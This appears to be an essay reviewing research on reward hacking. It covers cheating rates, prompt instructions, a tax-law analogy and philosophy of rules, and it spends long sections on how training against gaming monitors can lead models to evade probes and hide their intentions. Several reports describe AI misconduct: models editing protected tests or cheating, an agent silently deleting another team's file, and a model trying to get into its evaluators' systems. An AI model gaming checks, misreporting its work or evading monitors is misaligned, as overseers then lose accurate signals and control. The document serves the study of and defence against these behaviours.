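An instruction that only forbids cheating can fail almost completely. In 2025 METR tested different additions to the prompt of a task that o3 often hacked, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it still planned a hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. o3's answers after another hack suggest that it could already identify the hack as something the user would not want, in which case the extra instruction added no information.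 The ImpossibleBench prompts may have worked better on o3 because they specified what to do instead, although the tasks differed too.

Newer models are better at respecting an explicit boundary. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the larger impossible tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No model edited the protected tests in 46 runs without added pressure. The prompt's wording affected how the runs ended. Fable referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs under a strict prompt that marked the tests as frozen. In all seven runs with wording taken from ImpossibleBench, it stopped without referring the problem to a human.

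Zhang also tried a forged message claiming that someone had authorised the edit. Sol, given the strict prompt and unrestricted tools, then edited the tests in two of seven runs. Gemini did so in one of five runs under the ImpossibleBench wording, and restored the file on its next turn. The samples are tiny, and the main measure counts only edits to the test files, so it would miss a program that passed a contradictory test by keeping a record of calls.

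### How often current models cheat

The broadest recent measurements come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for additional models and describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

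| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is considerable, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash is at the bottom, yet it never touched the frozen tests in its ten unpressured runs in Zhang's experiment. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if a model respects the boundaries people state and is careless about those they don't.

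Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although Gray Swan found the two models level. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

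The post presents these findings, from a couple of days' work, as tentative. If they hold up, they make the results on prompts harder to interpret. The added line only stated that someone was measuring the model's behaviour, without clarifying the task or forbidding anything. A strict prompt that dwells on flawed tests might have some of its effect by similarly suggesting to the model that it is in an experiment about cheating. That effect would not carry over to work that nobody appears to be checking.

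*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes both possible misunderstanding and knowing violation of the rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI allows that some may have misunderstood what the rules permitted. But in other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

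### Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Legislatures faced this problem long before AI developers did. Taxpayers pay advisers to search the many specific rules of a tax code for arrangements that lower their tax in ways the legislators did not want. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, the legal counterpart of "do not exploit loopholes". If an arrangement satisfies every specific rule but fails a broader test of purpose or substance, the tax authority may cancel the advantage and collect the tax that a more ordinary transaction would have produced.

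The American version grew out of court decisions, above all *Gregory v. Helvering*. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had handed them over, she would have owed income tax on a dividend. Instead she created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it under a tax rule for corporate reorganisations, and dissolved the new company a few days later. She received the shares, sold them and declared a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate. Each step fitted the wording of the statute, but the Supreme Court held in 1935 that the transaction was not "the thing which the statute intended" and that she owed the tax on a dividend.

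From such cases American courts developed the economic substance doctrine, and in 2010 Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from those effects.

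A taxpayer who relies on the prospect of profit must show that the expected profit before tax is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. A taxpayer whose transaction fails faces a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if they did not disclose the relevant facts. Good faith is no defence. The statute leaves the courts to decide when the doctrine is "relevant".

The United Kingdom adopted its rule in the Finance Act 2013. It covers abusive arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The rule does not apply if someone could reasonably disagree with a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable. Parliament accepted missing more abusive schemes in order to have fewer false alarms. Among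 other circumstances, the court must consider any contrived steps and any intention to exploit shortcomings in the tax provisions. Such an intention comes very close to a legal definition of using a loophole. The court must also take into account the opinion of an independent advisory panel.

Advisers treat a general rule as one more condition to satisfy. A scheme that saves a company $10 million in tax and earns $20,000 before tax would probably fail the American test. The adviser therefore adds an investment that should earn $1.5 million, and the directors record a commercial reason for the whole transaction in their minutes. The statute names no percentage, so lawyers can argue over whether $1.5 million is "substantial" next to $10 million. Under the British test, an adviser needs only an arrangement that some reasonable people would defend. The adviser can try to meet that test by staying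 close to established practice that the tax authority has accepted, which the Act lists as a possible sign that an arrangement is not abusive.

For this reason tax authorities do not always want precise rules. In 2010 the US Internal Revenue Service announced that it did not intend to publish general guidance on the types of transaction the doctrine applies to. Advisers could use a list of safe transactions to see exactly how far they could go. But without one, companies with ordinary business reasons for a transaction cannot be sure where the limit is either.

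Penalties do not remove the incentive to search. Suppose that a scheme saves 100 in tax, that the authority detects and defeats it with probability p, and that the penalty is 40. If the scheme fails, the taxpayer pays the original 100, which was due anyway, and loses the extra 40. Compared with paying at the start, the expected gain is

100(1 − p) − 40p = 100 − 140p.

This is positive whenever p is below about 71 percent. Advisers' fees, interest and damage to reputation lower that figure, but a taxpayer who cares only about money will still use any scheme with a good enough chance of surviving.

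General rules are still useful. They make crude schemes like Gregory's unprofitable, and the remaining schemes have to include some real business, which costs money and carries risk. But even under a broader test, an adviser's client gains by passing, whatever the legislators intended.

### Who applies the rule against loopholes?

A rule against loopholes works only if someone recognises the loophole, and no further rule can fully do that for them. Immanuel Kant explained why in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To apply a rule, one has to decide whether a case falls under it. A second rule could guide that decision, but then one would have to decide how to apply the second rule, and so on without end. Kant concluded that applying rules takes judgement, a talent that people can exercise but cannot learn from rules. A doctor or a judge may therefore know many excellent rules and still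 misapply them.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When told this is wrong, he insists he is going on in the same way. He has taken the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000", and all the examples he has seen fit his version as well as the teacher's. The teacher can add an explanation, but the pupil can misread that too. If a rule had to get its meaning from an interpretation, any action could count as following it under some interpretation.

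An agent can also exploit the wording of the instruction "do not exploit loopholes." It has to decide what a loophole is, and if the designers supply a definition, it has to decide what the definition covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart likewise argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that canons for interpreting statutes can reduce uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

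Wittgenstein thought people can still follow rules, because there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. It shows in what we ordinarily call obeying the rule or going against it. People follow a signpost because they grew up with a custom of following signposts. Nearly everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000, without consulting a rule about how to read the rule. Hart likewise held that most cases are easy. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, and people argue only about marginal cases such as roller skates. When they cannot agree, a court settles the dispute through its authority, without needing a final rule that interprets itself, and its decision guides later cases.

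This is a good answer to the sceptical version of the regress, on which no instruction ever settles anything, and Hoang's results fit it well. In nine games out of ten, Astra did not treat deciding to consult Stockfish as its "own reasoning", although a pedant could argue that the new phrase still allows that reading. Language models learn from an enormous record of human practice and seem to pick up much of the ordinary sense of such phrases.

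The answer is weaker when a participant knows the practice and has a reason to depart from it. METR offered its human testers money for high scores and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did, although a few bent the rules in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. Most testers evidently did not treat the scoring code as something to exploit.

AI agents may also respond to a ruling differently from taxpayers. When a court strikes down a tax scheme, it describes the scheme in public, but other taxpayers then have good reason to avoid it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among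 those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so the example seems to have influenced them more than the label did.

### Trying to comply and being rewarded for passing

An agent that is trying to comply treats an instruction as information about what someone wants. Clearer wording gives it better information, and when the instruction doesn't cover a case, it can ask or choose the most likely meaning. It may still make mistakes, but it does not look for the reading that suits it best. Astra behaved much like this in the chess games once it had a definition. Most clients of an honest tax adviser are also trying to comply, so a plain rule is better for them than a vague one.

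A search that rewards passing makes no such use of the instruction. Take the coding agent from the earlier sections, whose honest work scores 0.60 while its three dishonest strategies score 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. Suppose that the designers add "do not exploit loopholes" to its prompt and leave the scoring as it is. Suppose also that the agent takes this seriously, so that it begins by trying each dishonest strategy once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100. Its average score is then

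0.997 × 0.60 + 0.001 × (1.00 + 0.95 + 0.90) = 0.60105.

Training still discourages honest work, which is only about 0.001 below the average, and reinforces rewriting the tests, which is about 0.40 above it. Because the agent rewrites the tests a tenth as often, its preference for doing so at first grows about a tenth as fast. The instruction therefore delays the problem, but it would fully protect the designers only if the agent never tried a dishonest strategy during training, or if training stopped early enough.

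A language model in use can resemble either description, since how it responds to an instruction depends on what its training rewarded. The low rates for some current models show that developers can produce agents that mostly comply, at least on the scenarios that Gray Swan tried. Training on the principles behind the rules may help. The wording of a prompt cannot produce compliance alone, because training depends on the score. An instruction affects the score only if someone or something detects when the agent breaks it and lowers the agent's score, so the designers are then relying on a test for gaming.

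## What happens when the test for gaming is part of the reward

When designers penalise whatever a gaming test flags, the agent is trained on a new score:

penalised score = task score − c × (probability that the gaming test flags the work)

Here c is the size of the penalty. Neither term measures whether the software works, so the penalised score is still a proxy. How good a proxy it is depends on how often the gaming test flags each strategy.

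Suppose that the gaming test flags the coding agent's four strategies at these rates:

| Strategy | Task score | Flag rate | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 10 | Score at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 2% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rewriting the tests | 1.00 | 95% | 0.05 | −8.50 | −18.00 |
| Hard-coding the answers | 0.95 | 50% | 0.45 | −4.05 | −9.05 |
| The unforeseen shortcut | 0.90 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

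With a penalty of 1, the two cruder strategies are no longer worthwhile, but the shortcut still scores higher than honest work, 0.85 to 0.58. The shortcut and honest work tie at a penalty of 10, and honest work scores higher above that.

The designers can mistake a drop in flags for success. Suppose they introduce a penalty of 1 when the agent already rewrites the tests nearly every time. Training moves the agent to the shortcut, and the share of flagged work falls from 95 to 5 percent even though none of the software works.

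If the gaming test flags the shortcut only 1 percent of the time, the average reward for the shortcut is higher than for honest work by 0.30 + 0.01c, where c is the penalty. No penalty can close this gap, because a larger penalty widens it.

### How large the penalty has to be

Write s for a strategy's task score and f for its flag rate. Honest work beats a gaming strategy only if

c × (f_gaming − f_honest) > s_gaming − s_honest.

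When gaming has the higher task score, honest work earns more reward only if the gaming test flags gaming more often than honest work and the penalty c exceeds the difference in scores divided by the difference in flag rates. This threshold is 0.43 for rewriting the tests, 0.73 for hard-coding and 10 for the shortcut, so c must exceed 10 to cover all three. In practice, designers can't calculate the required penalty because they don't know the flag rate of a strategy they haven't thought of.

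They cannot choose an enormous penalty either, because the gaming test sometimes flags honest work. Above a penalty of 30, honest work earns less than zero on average, so an agent would do better by submitting nothing, which is never flagged. The usable range here is from 10 to 30, and there would be no usable range if the test flagged the shortcut 3 percent of the time instead of 5.

Giving flagged work a score of zero removes the need to choose a penalty, but it requires a better test. Honest work then averages 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588, and the shortcut averages 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Honest work would average more only if the test flagged the shortcut more than about 35 percent of the time.

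Even with a well-chosen penalty, the score is still hackable as Skalse and colleagues strictly define it. At a penalty of 20, an agent that always takes the shortcut scores −0.10. An agent that works honestly nine times in ten and otherwise rewrites the tests scores −1.62, although it delivers working software 90 percent of the time. Always working honestly still scores highest, so this misranking matters only if training stops before the agent learns to do that.

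In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) derives a similar condition by modeling training as a form of natural selection. The agent can cheat openly, or accept a slightly lower payoff to cheat in a way that the monitor (a gaming test that runs during training) flags less often. Flagged cheating loses its reward and may also incur a penalty. Where the less visible kind of cheating has taken over, a penalty can remove it only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. In Hochberg's main example, the penalty has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. Designers could not work this out from the monitor's flags alone, because the flags do not show how often the monitor misses cheating.

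Hochberg's model also predicts that the problem will be worst on tasks the agent may be unable to solve, because honest work earns less reward on them while cheating earns the same on every task. If the only punishment is withholding the reward, the agent in the main example cheats whenever it puts the chance that a task is unsolvable above 8 percent. Similarly, the penalty needed to deter the coding agent from taking the shortcut rises from 10 to 30 on a task where honest work would score 0 instead of 0.60.

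### Measured effects of the penalty's size

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on programming problems with almost exactly this kind of score. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. They compared two monitors that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The HACKTRACE monitor reads the activations from when the model writes the code, and the self-report monitor reads those from when the model is given an additional question about its honesty.

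| Penalty weight | Cheating among passing solutions, HACKTRACE | Cheating among passing solutions, self-report monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% |

On a slightly different set of training problems, a weight of 2 reduced cheating from 85.1 percent to 2.4 percent with HACKTRACE and to 15.5 percent with the self-report monitor.

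The weak penalties fail because, on problems the model cannot solve, a shortcut would outscore an honest attempt even with a perfect monitor. At a weight of 0.5, a shortcut that passes the tests scores at least 0.5 even if the monitor flags it with full certainty, while an honest attempt that fails scores at most 0. A weight of 1 is the borderline case, where the outcome depended on the monitor and the length of training. When Jiang and colleagues extended some runs at this weight from 120 steps to as many as 360, cheating disappeared with HACKTRACE but was 50.9 percent with the self-report monitor.

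With HACKTRACE at a penalty weight of 10, honest passing solutions rose from about 8 to 27 per 100 attempts, so the strong penalties did not merely make the model give up. But the prompts in these experiments permitted shortcuts. Under a neutral prompt, the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of 4,000 runs, so the percentages in the table do not predict how often a deployed agent would cheat.

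How often a detector catches lies matters as much as the penalty for being caught. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave trained language models against lie detectors of varying sensitivity. With reinforcement learning, deception rose sharply as the detector caught fewer lies. Once it caught less than about 70 percent, the model answered the vast majority of questions deceptively. Deception rose much less with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This may be because DPO usually works from a fixed set of answers rather than continuing to search for new ones that score well.

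### When the model adapts to the monitor

So far the flag rates have been fixed, but training can change them. Hochberg describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which one language model solved coding tasks while a second read its reasoning. Training penalised the first model whenever the second detected cheating. The first model was more capable and better aligned after limited training, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

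Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied which features of a monitor make this more likely. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments where it learns to hack without any encouragement:

- In the first, it solves programming problems and can overwrite the tests.
- In the second, it answers patients' questions, and earns half the reward if it gives a wrong answer that agrees with the patient.
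- In the third, it writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of facts.

They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

For the programming problems, they built two monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which they trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the finished code. Each flag lowered the model's reward by as much as a correct solution raised it. Most runs still ended in hacking. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, while those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

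Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that make purely random errors. They randomly flipped some of the correct labels (hacking or not hacking) so that the monitor was right 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time. The 90 and 70 percent versions suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the models trained with them performed at least as well on the problems.

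Some of this follows from the size of the penalty. A correct solution earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag subtracts 3. Around the time hacking starts to rise sharply, the model solves about 35 percent of problems. With the 90 percent monitor, a hack averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points, and an honest attempt averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The same calculation works for the other monitors, using the rates Wong and colleagues measured for the real ones on a set of labelled solutions.

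| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Larger model as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe caught only half of the hacks, so hacking would have been worthwhile even if the model had never adapted to the probe. By these figures, hacking and honest work would earn about the same reward under the judge, whereas hacking would earn much more under the 70 percent monitor. Yet the judge did not do clearly better than the monitor, although it should have if only the rates mattered.

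### Why patterned errors matter more than their number

A monitor with random errors is equally likely to miss any hack, so the model gains nothing by switching to a different kind. But a real monitor's errors have a pattern. It may catch 67 percent of hacks overall but nearly all of one kind and few of another, and training will favour the kind it usually misses.

The coding agent's gaming test flags the three dishonest strategies at 95, 50 and 5 percent, an average of 50 percent. Suppose a new test flags each of them 50 percent of the time and, like the original, flags 2 percent of honest work. The agent tries the three strategies equally often at first, so both tests catch the same share of gaming before training. With the new test and a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0.50 for rewriting, 0.45 for hard-coding, 0.40 for the shortcut and 0.58 for honest work. With the original test,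 the penalty must be above 10 for honest work to get the highest reward.

A monitor's average accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward. Wong and colleagues compared four language models as judges, which did similarly well on the labelled solutions. But models trained against the most capable judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Over three runs, the accuracy of Qwen3 235B fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of the other three judges on the same work fell by 30 to 34 percent, even though they had played no part in those runs. Different judges evidently share some blind spots, which limits the benefit of combining them.

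Jiang and colleagues saw an even larger failure with a simple monitor that relies on which words appear in the code. On finished solutions to new problems, it rated a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest solution to the same problem about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent for one version of HACKTRACE. The monitor stopped working when it was used as a training penalty with a weight of 10. By step 240, its accuracy at this comparison on the model's own passing solutions had fallen from 96 to 14 percent, so it usually rated honest work as more suspicious than cheating. Cheating returned to 46 percent of passing solutions. HACKTRACE, which was not used in this training, flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts.

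Monitoring activations is not always safer, though. A monitor that checks structural features of the finished files also held up for 240 steps, with cheating at 1.2 percent, while the activation probe of Wong and colleagues failed. The probe probably did worse than HACKTRACE largely because of how the two were trained. HACKTRACE learned from about 133,000 labelled attempts by the same model at the same kind of task, and its successful penalties were mostly larger. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three of their own runs, it prevented all hacking in repeats of those runs. In runs with new seeds it still suppressed hacking, but the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score.

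### Pressing harder, and dropping flagged work

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, stronger penalties suppressed hacking more reliably but also increased the incentive to avoid being flagged by the monitor. With a graded penalty of up to twice the reward for a correct solution, 40 percent of runs collapsed into useless answers that the monitor did not flag. These runs correspond to the coding agent that submits nothing. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed.

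In one run with a sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, but training made the probe worse at detecting hacks. At first, the probe flagged about 60 percent of the model's answers, all of them false alarms. Training reduced these alarms partly by shifting the model's activations. When the researchers tested the probe on known hacks afterwards, it caught 48 percent of them, down from 89 percent.

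A gentler option is to drop flagged work from training without penalising it. With the probe, this stopped the shift in activations, although the model still hacked in some runs. Even with perfect labels, when every labelled hack was dropped, the model still hacked in four of ten runs. The labels counted a solution as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and did not solve the problem. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model still learned to overwrite tests.

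Wong and colleagues reduced hacking considerably with better design. They made their monitors flag work more readily, replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and, when the monitor was a probe, dropped flagged work instead of penalising it. With these changes, agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Easier problems helped even without a monitor. The model hacked in all ten unmonitored runs on the hard programming problems and in six of ten on the easy ones, as one would expect if models hack less when honest work can earn more reward.

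### Through the reward or through the loss

A monitor that reads activations can be used in training in two ways. In reward shaping, its output changes the reward for a piece of work, and training makes that kind of work more or less likely. Alternatively, the monitor's score can be added to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The training algorithm can then calculate how to change each weight to lower that score. Training may lower the score by making the model honest, or by altering the activations while the model behaves as before.

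Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared the two methods on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They built their main monitor before the model had learned to hack, using examples of honest and dishonest solutions written by another language model. The monitor compresses the activations into a short running summary and scores each token, or fragment of text. They kept the monitor fixed while they trained the model for 720 steps with three seeds. They then tested whether the monitor still raised an alarm when the trained models read 278 known hacking responses.

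| Use of the monitor | Hacking during training | Alarms on known hacks at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Near zero with all three seeds | On nearly all of them |
| Penalty in the loss | Low for about 300 steps, then returned with all three seeds | None |

Reward shaping also increased the share of new problems that the model solved honestly, compared with training without a monitor. A simple linear probe worked about equally well for reward shaping, so the success did not depend on the main monitor's special design. But reward shaping failed with a cruder monitor, based on the difference between average activations in hacking and honest work. That monitor also flagged ordinary text, and the researchers stopped its run at step 90 after the reward had fallen to zero.

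Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried four monitors as penalties in the loss, and all four stopped flagging the known hacks with every seed. One of them, a variant of the main monitor, kept hacking near zero with two seeds but failed with the third. It had stopped flagging the known hacks in all three cases, so the absence of flags no longer distinguished an honest model from a hacking one.

The information may still have been there, since the main monitor ranked hacking tokens above honest ones almost perfectly, but its scores no longer reached the original alarm threshold. Recalibrating the monitor might restore the alarms, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this. They also tested the monitors on supplied text rather than on new hacks written by the trained models, which might have looked different.

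Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their original probes stayed largely reliable when the training algorithm could not calculate how to change the activations to lower the score. When it could, the probe in their reward-hacking experiment became much worse, even though training had suppressed the hacking. In most settings, fitting a new probe after training made the behaviour detectable again.

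The risk remains even when the monitor is kept out of the loss. Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties were enough to shift activations, usually after hacking had become common. Reward shaping gives the optimiser less information about the monitor, but it still rewards whatever the monitor misses.

### What a low monitor score is worth after training

Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which probes for deception supplied the penalty. The models earned reward for passing a visible test, while the researchers held back further tests. In 75 of the 119 runs where the probe's average score ended low, the model's pass rate on the visible test was more than 10 percentage points above its pass rate on all the tests. This gap means that many solutions passed the visible test but not the rest, though it does not prove that the models cheated deliberately.

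The penalties still made large gaps less common. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, 46 of 86 with the weakest penalty and 13 of 90 with the strongest. Training against a monitor can therefore reduce gaming while making the monitor's score a worse measure of the gaming that remains.

Some developers therefore keep certain monitors out of the reward. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does not change the reward for work that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising that work might teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. This protects the monitor from being gamed during training, but the flagged behaviour keeps its reward unless the developers fix the task that rewarded it. The protection is also incomplete if they use the monitor to decide which version of a model to release, since choosing the version with the fewest flags also selects for misbehaviour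 that the monitor misses.

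## Why recognising gaming is about as hard as judging the goal

A teacher can sometimes catch cheating without knowing the right answers. If two students hand in the same odd answers, one of them probably copied. A test for gaming might similarly detect signs of cheating without judging whether the work is any good.

This works well for particular methods of cheating. Comparing two files shows whether an agent changed the tests, and nobody has to understand the program. But a check like this, like a list of bans, covers only the methods its designers thought of. A general test for gaming has to catch every way of scoring well while failing the goal. If it never made a mistake, all high-scoring work that passed it would meet the goal, so it would also be a perfect judge of high-scoring work. Building it is therefore at least as hard as building that judge.

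In practice, a test for gaming only has to be good enough, and a useful one may still be much easier to build than an equally useful judge of the goal. How much easier depends on what information about the goal the test uses.

### What the training record leaves out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic check, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. An accepted error is an answer that the verifier accepts but that fails the intended task, such as a program that passes the available tests but breaks on other inputs. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepted errors.

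Suppose a coding agent writes program A 40 percent of the time and programs B and C 30 percent each. A and B pass the tests and C fails them. Only one of A and B really works, but the tests do not reveal which.

Training makes C rarer. It also changes the balance between A and B, even though both earn the same reward. In the simplest kind of policy, which has a separate preference for each program, the logarithm of the ratio of A to B initially changes at the rate

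P(C) × (P(A) − P(B)) = 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.03.

A gains on B because A was already more common, whether or not A works. In simulations of a richer policy, Moya and colleagues found that the starting mix mattered in a similar way. When errors made up a tenth of the accepted answers at the start, correctness rose with the reward. At three tenths, correctness rose and then fell, and at half, it fell throughout.

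One might hope that a monitor could notice the decline by watching the training closely. Moya and colleagues allow it the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts, model parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no other information about correctness. They then prove three limits:

- **Detection:** no monitor can distinguish a case with accepted errors from a case without any. It raises the alarm equally often in both.
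- **Identification:** even if a monitor knows that accepted errors exist, it cannot guarantee the right label for any accepted answer. For each one, some possible truth makes the monitor wrong at least half the time.
- **Control:** no method of adjusting the training can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer without correct answers becoming rarer too.

The proofs compare two training runs that use the same random choices and differ only in which programs really work. Both runs start from the same policy, so the agent writes the same program, the verifier gives the same verdict, and training makes the same update. The records therefore stay identical at every step. If a monitor reading them raises an alarm 70 percent of the time when only A works, it does so equally often when A and B both work. If it labels A correct 80 percent of the time, it is wrong about A 20 percent of the time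 when only A works and 80 percent when only B works.

Control fails because an adjustment that helps under one possible truth does harm under the other:

| Adjustment | If only A works | If only B works |
|---|---|---|
| Move 10 points from B to A | Errors fall from 30% to 20% | Errors rise from 40% to 50% |
| Move 10 points from A to B | Errors rise from 30% to 40% | Errors fall from 40% to 30% |
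| Move 5 points each from A and B to C | Errors fall to 25%, but correct programs fall from 40% to 35% | Errors fall to 35%, but correct programs fall from 30% to 25% |

The same limit applies to regularisation, a common safeguard that penalises certain changes to the policy, such as moving far from its starting point. Moya and colleagues simulated a penalty on how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters. Without the penalty, training both reduced errors and preserved correct answers at every recorded moment under one possible truth, but never under the other. With the heaviest penalty, it never did both under the first truth, and did both less than a quarter of the time under the second.

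### Where the monitor's knowledge comes from

These worst-case results concern methods that must work under every possibility consistent with the verdicts, however absurd. One such possibility is that a program that ignores its input and prints "4" sorts correctly. Anyone who reads the program can rule that out. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can exclude the possibilities their proofs depend on, and that a monitor may do well on a particular task.

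The monitors in the previous section could be useful despite the theorems because they had outside information, either from labelled examples of cheating or from a language model's general training. The theorems show that a monitor needs such information and that more data from the same verifier cannot replace it.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already used a similar swap in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) to prove a limit on agents that learn from a faulty reward. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because its sensor short-circuits there. The robot cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round.

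Their proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r but the robot observes the same rewards. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. If any true reward and any sensor fault are possible, the worst-case loss of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, since without further assumptions nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. One of their remedies is to give the robot richer data, such as stories or a supervisor's occasional labels, so that it can learn about the shower without relying on a sensor that fails there.

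### What audits add

An audit supplies the missing information by revealing whether a particular accepted answer is correct. In the example with programs A and B, one audit is enough, because if A is broken, B must be the one that works. Real tasks have far more possible answers, so designers need a way to use audits of some answers to improve the rest.

Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, estimates at each training step which parameter change would make the audited errors more common, and pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. But correct answers depend on the same parameters as errors, so this push could make correct answers less common too. The method therefore removes the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

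Their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which this works:

- The probabilities of correct answers and accepted errors change smoothly with the parameters, and neither reaches zero.
- The audits cover every accepted error that the policy could produce during the period.
- The correction stays strong enough throughout, relative to the share of errors.

Under the first two conditions, accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common whenever the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. The third condition gives a bound over time. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are errors, λ the size of the correction, κ its guaranteed effectiveness and D a ceiling on the pressure towards errors. Then

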